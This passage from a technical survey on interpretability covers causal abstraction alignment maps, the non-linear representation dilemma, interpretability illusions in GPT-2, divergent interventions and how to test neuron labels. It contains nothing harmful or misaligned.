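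Flexible maps don't always succeed. A program that stores the identity of the first object scored about 0.50 with all three kinds of map, even though the hidden states seem to contain that identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small. The search method may therefore be responsible for a low score with a flexible map as well as a high one.

The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If we restrict the map, we may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. Without the restriction, a good score is only weak evidence that the variables are in the network, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

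### When a linear map is already too flexible

A milder form of the problem appears even when the map is linear. Sutter and colleagues use "linear" to mean orthogonal. An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves lengths and angles, so its axes are always at right angles. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so two variables can lie along directions at any angle.

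Grant and colleagues tried both on their counting networks. For the GRUs, the IIAs on the main task and on the version in which one token serves as both demonstration and response were:

| Variable swapped | Program | Main task, orthogonal | Main task, linear | Shared token, orthogonal | Shared token, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Up-Down | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.370 | 0.991 |
| Phase | Up-Down | 0.937 | 0.988 | 0.373 | 0.992 |
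| Demo Count | Up-Up | 0.481 | 0.917 | 0.250 | 0.974 |
| Resp Count | Up-Up | 0.417 | 0.922 | 0.402 | 0.981 |

On the main task, linear maps shrink Up-Down's lead from almost 50 points to about 7. On the shared-token task, they raise both programs' scores from failing levels to over 0.95. With linear maps, the LSTMs score at least 0.97 for both programs on both tasks.

Grant and colleagues suggest that this happens because one program's variables are simple combinations of the other's. After seven demonstration tokens and three responses, Up-Up has a Demo Count of 7 and a Resp Count of 3, and Up-Down has a Count of 7 − 3 = 4. Suppose a network stores the number of responses still to come (4) and the number already given (3) along two directions at right angles, with no separate variable for the Demo Count. We try to copy in a Demo Count of 9 from another run. If the network follows Up-Up,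 it should then give 9 − 3 = 6 more responses.

A linear map can convert the two stored numbers into their sum and the number of responses given, which makes the state (7, 3). Changing the 7 to 9 gives (9, 3), which converts back to 9 − 3 = 6 responses to come and 3 given. The network then produces six more responses, as Up-Up predicts.

An orthogonal map can't do this. If one of its axes follows the sum, the other must be perpendicular and so follows the *difference* between the stored numbers, 4 − 3 = 1. (The map also rescales both axes by the same amount, which doesn't affect the result.) Changing the sum to 9 while keeping the difference at 1 leaves the network with 5 responses to come and 4 given. The swap fails because the network then produces 5 more responses.

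A high linear score for Up-Up still implies that the hidden state contains more than the difference between the two counts. If a network stored only the difference, its state would be the same after seven demonstrations and three responses as after five and one, and no map could recover the Demo Count. But the score doesn't imply that the network keeps the two counts as separate variables. Grant and colleagues are similarly careful about the shared-token GRUs. They conclude only that an invertible linear map can recover variables like Count and Phase from these networks and that changing those variables controls the networks' behaviour, not that the networks have a distinct Count and Phase, as the GRUs trained on the main task do. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network.

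Linear maps also don't fit every program. For the program that resets its progress at the trigger and then advances in steps of varying size, they reached 0.722 in a GRU trained on the main task and 0.894 in one trained with the shared token. The fit may be worse because this program's progress depends on the ratio of responses to demonstrations, which no weighted sum of the two counts can reproduce in general. After seven demonstrations and three responses, for example, progress is 20 × 3/7, or about 8.6. But 0.894 would look like a success to a researcher with no other program to compare it with.

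Limiting the number of coordinates restores some of the contrast. When Grant and colleagues allowed each variable only one coordinate, the linear map scored 0.944 for the Count and 0.758 for the Demo Count in GRUs trained on the main task. In LSTMs the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.924 and 0.912.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. However, limiting the search to rotations can miss a variable, since the same paper finds that rotations alone fail to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need a more flexible map.

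### Several programs for one network

Even a careful search may leave more than one candidate program. Sutter and colleagues and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, both cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that several algorithms can match the same network and one algorithm can match several different parts of it. This applies whether researchers start with a program and look for it in the network, or start with the parts that drive the behaviour and try to work out what they compute. Sun and Toneva conclude that matching a proposed algorithm is necessary for an interpretation but doesn't guarantee that the network implements it.

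If the surviving programs predict the same result for every intervention of interest, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. If they disagree about some intervention, a researcher can run it to choose between them. The harm comes when a researcher tests only one program and then describes it as *the* algorithm.

Sun and Toneva instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying what that algorithm is. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

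The method was calibrated on networks whose algorithms were known. Six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once were each built into a transformer, and 100 versions of each were generated. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. The four programs that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. Earlier studies had also found different mechanisms in the two families.

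This avoids proposing an algorithm, but it can't establish that a subspace is a count, because it doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It also measures similarity by how well a linear map converts one network's hidden states into the other's, so the question of which maps to allow arises again, this time for maps between networks.

### Restricting the map

The simplest protection against a map that creates variables is to allow only simple maps. Defenders of causal abstraction regard some such restriction as part of the claim that a network implements a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger and colleagues) ties the dispute over linearity to the question of which operations on a network may count as evidence for that claim. On this view, the theorem describes what happens when every operation counts, and the remedy is to argue for a narrower set. This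 seems right, since nobody would accept a lookup table of a program's answers as a discovery about the network, but it leaves open where to draw the line between a lookup table and a rotation.

The evidence that neural networks store variables linearly is mixed. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. They noted that some features in these models need several dimensions but are still linear. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them in clearly non-linear "onion" representations, and researchers disagree about whether a model trained on the board game Othello stores the board non-linearly. The absence of examples in large models is weaker evidence than it seems, because most studies have searched with linear maps, which would probably miss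 a non-linear variable. Neuroscientists have the same dispute about the linear maps they often fit between brain recordings and computer models. Some think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, and others think they are needlessly restrictive.

In the language-model experiments, the orthogonal map sometimes reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even a map this simple may partly learn the task itself.

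### Held-out values and untrained controls

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on entries it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The non-linear map had low IIA on the new names, although it had generalised well to new swaps when both sets used the same names. The usual random split of the data is therefore too weak a check. A better check holds out whole values of the variable, or of whatever it is supposed to abstract from, such as names. In the counting task, for example, a researcher could train the map without any swap that involves a count of 4, 9, 14 or 17 and then test it on swaps that do.

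Success on held-out values is good evidence, because a real variable for the order of the names should work for any names. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have no general variable, or the training set may have contained too few names for a flexible map to find one.

Untrained networks provide another control. The researcher keeps the same architecture, kind of map and swaps, but replaces the trained weights with random ones and trains a new map. If the score is just as high, the original score is no evidence of anything the network learned. This control takes little compute and would have immediately revealed the problem with the eight-layer map. It is also necessary for simple maps, because earlier studies that applied causal abstraction to random networks sometimes found scores above chance.

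The comparison between trained and untrained networks isn't perfectly neutral, however, because training also changes how easily a map can create a variable that the network doesn't have. Fully trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters had a lower IIA under the non-linear map than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of small models spread out along only a few directions, which makes the information in them harder for the map to extract. A large gap in favour of the trained network is reassuring, but its size doesn't measure how much of the trained network's score comes from a real variable.

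One could also keep the trained network and scramble the task. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for probes that do this, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) have applied the idea to causal abstraction.

### Rival programs and map complexity

Comparing rival programs tests whether the trained network matches one program better than another that solves the same task, which an untrained network can't show. The comparison is fair only if each program gets the same kind of map, the same number of coordinates, and swaps drawn from the same sequences. Its value also depends on how strong the rivals are. Up-Up is a weak rival to Up-Down under a linear map, and even orthogonal maps don't always separate their scores by much. In LSTMs trained with the shared token, Up-Up's Demo Count and Resp Count reached 0.860 and 0.801, not far below the 0.958 for Up-Down's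 Count.

Because any single choice of map can be challenged, researchers can report scores for a range of maps, from individual neurons through orthogonal and linear maps to increasingly large non-linear ones. They can report the same scores for an untrained network and for at least one rival program. The case for the variable is strong if a simple map already scores well on the trained network and badly on both comparisons. If the trained network scores higher than the comparisons only at one intermediate level of complexity, the case depends on a reason for choosing that level.

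No accepted rule supplies that reason. Researchers who study probes had the same debate and made several proposals, including plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how compactly one can describe the probe together with its errors, but none settled it. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the 410-million-parameter model, the orthogonal map's score followed the model's performance much more closely than the non-linear map's did. They are inclined to read this as support for linear representations but say that they cannot justify the inclination formally. They advise deciding case by case, and restricting the map to linear functions where there is independent reason to think that the variable is stored linearly. *Parasite Features* puts more weight on the risk of missing something. It recommends moving to more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and then checking rigorously whether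 the pathways they find are real.

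## Checking that interventions keep the network in states it normally reaches

A swap joins part of one hidden state to part of another. Each original state is natural, meaning that some input produces it, but the combination may not be. The network still computes an output from the combination, and that output may match the program's prediction while depending on parts of the network that do nothing in an ordinary run. Restricting the alignment map to a rotation doesn't prevent this.

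### One direction made from two unrelated ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a single direction. Suppose a feature has two values, and two neurons hold (−1, 0) for the first value and (1, 0) for the second. Neuron 1 follows the feature but is causally disconnected, meaning that nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output.

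Swapping neuron 1 has no effect because later layers ignore it. Swapping neuron 2 has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0. Now swap along the diagonal between them, the direction (0.71, 0.71):

- The source (−1, 0) has a diagonal part of (−0.5, −0.5).
- The target (1, 0) has a diagonal part of (0.5, 0.5) and a remainder of (0.5, −0.5).
- The swap keeps the target's remainder and adds the source's diagonal part, giving (0, −1).

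Neuron 2 is now −1, a value it never takes on a real input, and the output changes. The diagonal direction varies with the feature only because it includes neuron 1, and it affects the output only because it includes neuron 2. DAS may well select this direction, since it searches for any direction whose swap has the predicted effect. An equal mixture of the two neurons also has the largest effect, because the change in neuron 2 is proportional to cos α sin α, where α is the angle between the direction and neuron 1, and this product is largest at 45 degrees.

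The paper also gives a toy network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three hidden neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. With 1 as the target and 5 as the source, swapping neuron 3 turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Swapping along the diagonal of neurons 1 and 2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. IIA is perfect in both cases. Makelov and colleagues regard neuron 3 as the one that carries the number, and the diagonal's success as an interpretability illusion.

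### The illusion in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer has attention and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, which a matrix compresses to 768 before they are added to the stream. Changes to the hidden numbers along at least 2,304 independent directions therefore have no effect on anything later.

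Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification, where the model has to name the recipient rather than the giver. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the two names into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the right name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

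The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then split each direction into a connected part, which later components can use, and a disconnected part. For the MLP, the compressing matrix determines the split. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to some later component, so there they defined the connected part as what the three main name-picking heads could use.

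They measured, in log-odds, how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it. The test sentences used new names, places, objects and wording.

| What was patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
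| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| All of the MLP's hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. Replacing all the MLP's hidden activations, which would also transfer any variable stored there, slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both comparisons.

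A larger subspace did not fix the problem. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, patching reduced the preference by 62%, but this dropped to 17% when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts of each direction separately. In the residual stream, the reductions were 190% and 200%.

The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. The direction therefore seems to depend on the MLP's position in the network. The MLP receives the order of the names from the residual stream, so some of its hidden directions vary with that order. Its output matrix can also write to almost any direction of the stream, including the one that later heads use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a similar direction in any MLP between two components that communicate through the stream,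 even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part of that direction or the entire MLP. They link this to ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by slightly adjusting an MLP's weights. ROME also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. An edit can work by creating a new pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

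### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They think the directions are facts about how the network distributes information, and that interpretability methods should be able to find them.

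They first argue that splitting a direction into parts can lead researchers to reject good directions. The toy network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so neuron 3 has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine therefore loses 80% of its effect.

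However, this calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. An ordinary swap uses a direction of length 1, which gives an output of 5, with no loss. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the parts and expect this to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss. The rescaled test can't detect the supposed illusion either, because the connected part of the diagonal points the same way as neuron 3's connected part and so also gives 5. The toy network has only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones there. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP has up to 768 dimensions.

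Both sides recognise a more basic ambiguity in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of its hidden layer, the diagonal takes over the role of neuron 3. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two ways. Calling one of these ways an illusion assumes that the original neurons are the right units. In GPT-2, a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reply that MLPs and attention heads have observably different functions, which is a reason to keep them separate. This argument is reasonable, but its evidence comes from outside the swap test.

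Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model does the task correctly over 90% of the time. They read this as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage reduction in log-odds can be misleading. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%, but nothing has changed in practice. In this experiment, the model's initial preference was much stronger, averaging about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds would leave about 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial change for one of several components that carry the signal, even if it rarely changes the answer.

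The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass that test by matching a trivial program that always returns the source's answer. To show that the direction carried anything more general, they would have had to test it on other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The order of the names emerged mainly in the attention part of layer 8, where IIA reached about 48%. The two groups agree that the MLP does not normally supply the order of the names. Anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction without the concept of an illusion.

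Makelov and colleagues are right that the effect of a swap doesn't establish that the network normally uses the direction, and the random MLP result is hard to explain otherwise. A large disconnected part doesn't disprove such use either, as Wu and colleagues rightly argue. But neither experiment produced a direction that changes most answers on held-out inputs through a dormant pathway, which would be the most worrying case. The names direction changed few answers, and the facts directions weren't tested on held-out inputs.

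### Unnatural states can be harmless

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues call a state divergent if an intervention has moved it away from the natural states with the intended value. Swapping coordinates between natural states can easily produce a divergent one. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that such swaps are guaranteed to give natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' values is itself natural. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes.

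They also measured divergence in Llama models for three methods: DAS, adding the average difference between two groups of states, and reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a hidden state using a few active features). With all three, the altered states differed from natural states by more than the natural baseline. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

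Divergence is harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. For a later computation ψ and a set *X* of hidden states, the harmless changes *v* include those that satisfy:

ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*

Suppose, for example, that a counting network stores the phase as a number but uses only its sign. During the demonstration, this number is −1.1 when the count is 1 and −1.5 when the count is 5. Copying the phase from the first state into the second gives a count of 5 with a phase of −1.1, a pair that never occurs naturally. The network still behaves as before because the sign hasn't changed.

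Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. In the toy copying network, the unnatural states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) both give the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5). Both are harmless if the claim is only about how the hidden layer as a whole affects the output. But (3, 2, 1) is misleading if the claim is about which neurons carry the number, because it uses neuron 2, which is normally 0.

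### When unnatural states mislead

Grant, Han and colleagues call a part of the network a hidden pathway if it is inactive for natural states in a given context but an intervention activates it. They illustrate this with a small classifier that has four input numbers and three units:

- Unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

Negative results become 0, and the classifier outputs "A" if the three units sum to more than 0. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the units. Unit 3 is 0 for all four states.

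Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the classifier answers "A". But units 1 and 2 are still 0, and the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates. The output supports the researcher's hypothesis but doesn't show how the classifier normally recognises A.

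Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer is no longer "A". Grant, Han and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. The check is imperfect because the new state, halfway between two natural states, is not itself natural.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the classifier, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, "C". Without the intervention, the classifier never answers "C" when the signal is below 1. After the same intervention on the first B state, it answers "A" when the signal is below 0.75 but "C" when the signal is 0.8. A researcher who tested only weak signals would conclude that the intervention only turns B into A. Ruling out every such effect would require testing every context, which is rarely possible.

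### A penalty for unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues propose training the alignment map to keep swapped states close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural states that have the values the swapped state is supposed to have and average them. If a swap should give a count of 5 during the demonstration, for example, the average is over natural demonstration states with a count of 5. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is:

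½‖*ĥ* − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*_CL)

Here *ĥ* is the swapped state, *h*_CL is the average and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The first term penalises distance between the two vectors, and the second rewards them for pointing the same way. The researchers add the penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS objective.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. The researchers also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces of the proposed variables, using artificial states with ten classes. Compared with the ordinary objective, training with this penalty alone reduced divergence in the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept IIA about the same (0.999, compared with 0.997). The penalty also improved IIA when they trained the map on one group of classes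 and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

These results are promising, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from artificial data. The penalty applies equally to harmless and misleading divergence, and a state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural states with the right combination of values. The language-model dataset contained few such states, so the researchers had to generate more inputs.

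A very flexible map could send each swapped state very close to a natural state that gives the desired answer, so natural-looking states are not enough to validate such a map.

### Checks to run

**Distance from natural states.** A researcher should compare the swapped states with natural states that have the intended values, and use the distance between separate sets of natural states as the baseline. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score another model's answers), automates a version of this. It fits a Gaussian to natural states and computes the Mahalanobis distance:

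*D* = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

*D* is the distance of a state *a* from the mean μ, adjusted for how much natural states vary in each direction, as given by the covariance matrix Σ. By default, the library flags a patched state when *D* exceeds 2. It then classifies the divergence as harmless if the patch's effect is less than 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and as pernicious otherwise.

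It is safer to set the cutoff for *D* from held-out natural states than to use a fixed value such as 2. For a Gaussian in *d* dimensions, *D*² averages *d*, so a typical natural state with 768 numbers has a *D* of about 28, and a cutoff of 2 would flag almost every state unless the distance is rescaled. The size of an intervention's effect is also a poor guide to harm, because swapping a genuine variable should have a large effect, and an intervention with a small effect in one context may have a larger one in another.

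Distance from the network's natural states isn't enough to identify the illusion. In the toy network, these states lie on the line (*x*, 0, *x*). Swapping neuron 3 produces a state 2.83 from this line, while the diagonal swap, the supposedly illusory one, produces a state only 2.45 from it.

Grant, Han and colleagues suggest a more direct test. The researcher finds the natural states nearest to the swapped state, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the swapped state that lies off that surface. The researcher then adds this part to many natural states. If the network's outputs stay the same, the divergence is probably harmless.

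If a direction lies in an MLP, researchers should patch its connected and disconnected parts separately, with each scaled to length 1. If the connected part alone has most of the effect, the illusion is unlikely. Otherwise, they should find out what normally varies along the direction. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual-stream direction and found that only the expected heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote the order of the names to it. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the later heads were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

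They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all the information at a position must pass. A search there may still choose the wrong direction, but the information is somewhere in the state. In an MLP, DAS can find a variable even when the network carries that information entirely around the MLP.

**Agreement between patching and ablations.** An ablation removes information, for example by replacing part of a state with its average over many inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes patching as strongest when combined with ablations, held-out prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

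The ablation has to cover the whole component that contains the direction. Ablating only the diagonal in the toy network is misleading because it activates neuron 2, just as the swap did. The output then equals the average input, whatever the actual input is, which makes the diagonal look essential. Replacing both neurons 1 and 2 with their averages leaves the output correct. If a network performs normally without a component, but swapping one direction inside it changes the answer, the swap probably created the effect.

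Such a disagreement can have other explanations. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components sometimes take over after an ablation, which can make an important component look unnecessary. A component may also contain two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues, and Grant, Han and colleagues, consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models but can't rule it out.

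Changing one variable should not disturb behaviour that doesn't depend on it. Swapping the Count should change how many responses follow, but the network should still produce the right kind of token and respond normally to a trigger. Swapping the order of two names should not change the model's answer to an unrelated question later in the text. The researcher should repeat the same swap in varied contexts, including ones where the variable is irrelevant, and check all the output probabilities as well as the top answer.

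It also helps to know how much any disturbance of similar size would change the network's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) repeats its patching procedure with random vectors in place of real activations. It ranks attention heads by how well the random patches work and then patches the best ones together, so the control can select favourable heads just as the real experiment does. If random patches work as well as real ones, the effect may only reflect disruption. Even if they work less well, the real patches may still be using a dormant pathway, because a random vector is unlikely to point in the particular direction that a search would find.

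## Checking that the label names the right concept, and for which inputs

A swap can work through a network's ordinary pathways without showing which label is right for the variable. If two labels give the same value on every input in the test, no result on those inputs can distinguish them, so the researcher has to find inputs on which they differ.

### Inputs that separate two labels

In the counting task, at least three labels fit a variable that equals 3 after three demonstration tokens. Written as rules, they give these values:

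| Sequence so far | Count: demonstration tokens minus responses | Position: tokens since the start marker | Length: all tokens before the trigger, minus responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three demonstration tokens | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Five demonstration tokens, the trigger, two responses | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Three demonstration tokens and two void tokens | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The second sequence, though ordinary, is enough to distinguish a count from a position. If we copy the variable from that run into a run that is still in its demonstration, and then give the trigger, the network should give three responses if the variable is a count and eight if it is a position. The length label also predicts three, so this test can't distinguish it from a count. Copying from the third sequence can, because the network should then give five responses instead of three.

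If a network was trained without void tokens, its wrong answer on a sequence containing one may only mean that the token was unfamiliar. The networks that Grant and colleagues trained with void tokens avoid this problem, but their behaviour doesn't show what to call the variable in the original networks. New combinations of familiar tokens, as in the second sequence, are a better test where they exist.

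Researchers cannot rule out every rival label, but they can list the properties that vary with the proposed property in the test data, build inputs in which each one varies separately from it, and write down the result each label implies before running the swaps.

### Labels taken from the strongest examples

Many labels come from a quicker method, in which the researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can produce a different label for each dataset. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a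 briefcase, pocket or coat.

The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from *random directions* in the hidden state. A recognisable theme among the strongest examples is therefore not evidence that a direction is special. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

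Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the hidden states. BERT gives similar sentences similar states, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes that topic.

They also looked for concepts that follow a direction. They sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In any single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would give in all four, so some directions have a general meaning, but most of the trends held only in some of the collections.

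BERT dates from 2018, and the figures may not carry over to current models. But the explanation would apply to any network that places similar inputs close together.

### Testing a written explanation

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each explanation as the claim that its neuron is active on all the phrases the explanation describes and on no others.

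On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases the neurons responded to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

All 300 explanations had an original score of at least 0.8. That score was the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation, measured on five text extracts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues show why this misses errors, using the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test can only reveal this if a random extract contains "2001". If 0.1% of extracts contain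 it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A test that deliberately samples phrases covered by the label would find the error at once.

They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect behaviour. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons carries the year, copying their activations from this run into the run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons labelled with numbers had more. In every task, neurons chosen because they responded only to the relevant words had a far larger effect, so the explanations had missed useful neurons.

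Some of the failure comes from testing neurons one at a time, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A label can correctly describe what a neuron responds to even if that neuron has little effect on its own.

Labels can also be vague. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and over 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". A vague label is hard to refute because a defender can stretch it to fit almost any result. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. A more modest remedy is to list in advance some phrases the label includes and some near misses it excludes.

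Later methods test explanations more carefully, both on contexts where the feature is active and on contexts where it is not. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model writes an explanation, and a separate step checks how well it predicts which contexts are which. But the score also depends on which models write and check the explanations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations of important features in the language model Pythia-1.4B had an average AUROC of 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote them and a Mistral model scored them, and 0.669 when the two models swapped roles. The features were the same both times, so a low score may mean that the explainer missed a concept or that the scorer could not apply the explanation.

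### Whether the label holds at weak activation

Strong activations are rare, and together they may affect the output less than weak ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 1% of inputs and 1 on another 50%, and its effect on the output is proportional to its activation. Averaged over all inputs, the strong activations contribute 0.1 and the weak ones 0.5. A label that fits only the strong activations would account for a sixth of the neuron's average effect.

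Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small share of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead assigns different concepts to different ranges of the same neuron's activation, with little overlap between them. Suppressing only the range for one concept disturbed other concepts up to 25 percentage points less than suppressing the whole neuron.

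Sparse autoencoder features, which should be easier to interpret than neurons, have a milder form of the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanations of these features scored significantly lower on random text alone than on a mixture of random text and top examples, but still higher than explanations for the baselines.

To check a label, a researcher can divide the feature's activations into bands, sample the same number of inputs from each, and measure separately how often the label fits. Swaps should use sources from every band too. If the label fits only in the top band, it should say so. (Whether one can round the feature to a few levels is a separate question.)

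### Features that split and features with gaps

A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions, called latents. Its encoder computes how active each latent should be, and its decoder adds up the active directions to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with little activity. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reward can make a latent that looks easy to label stay inactive on some inputs that fit the label.

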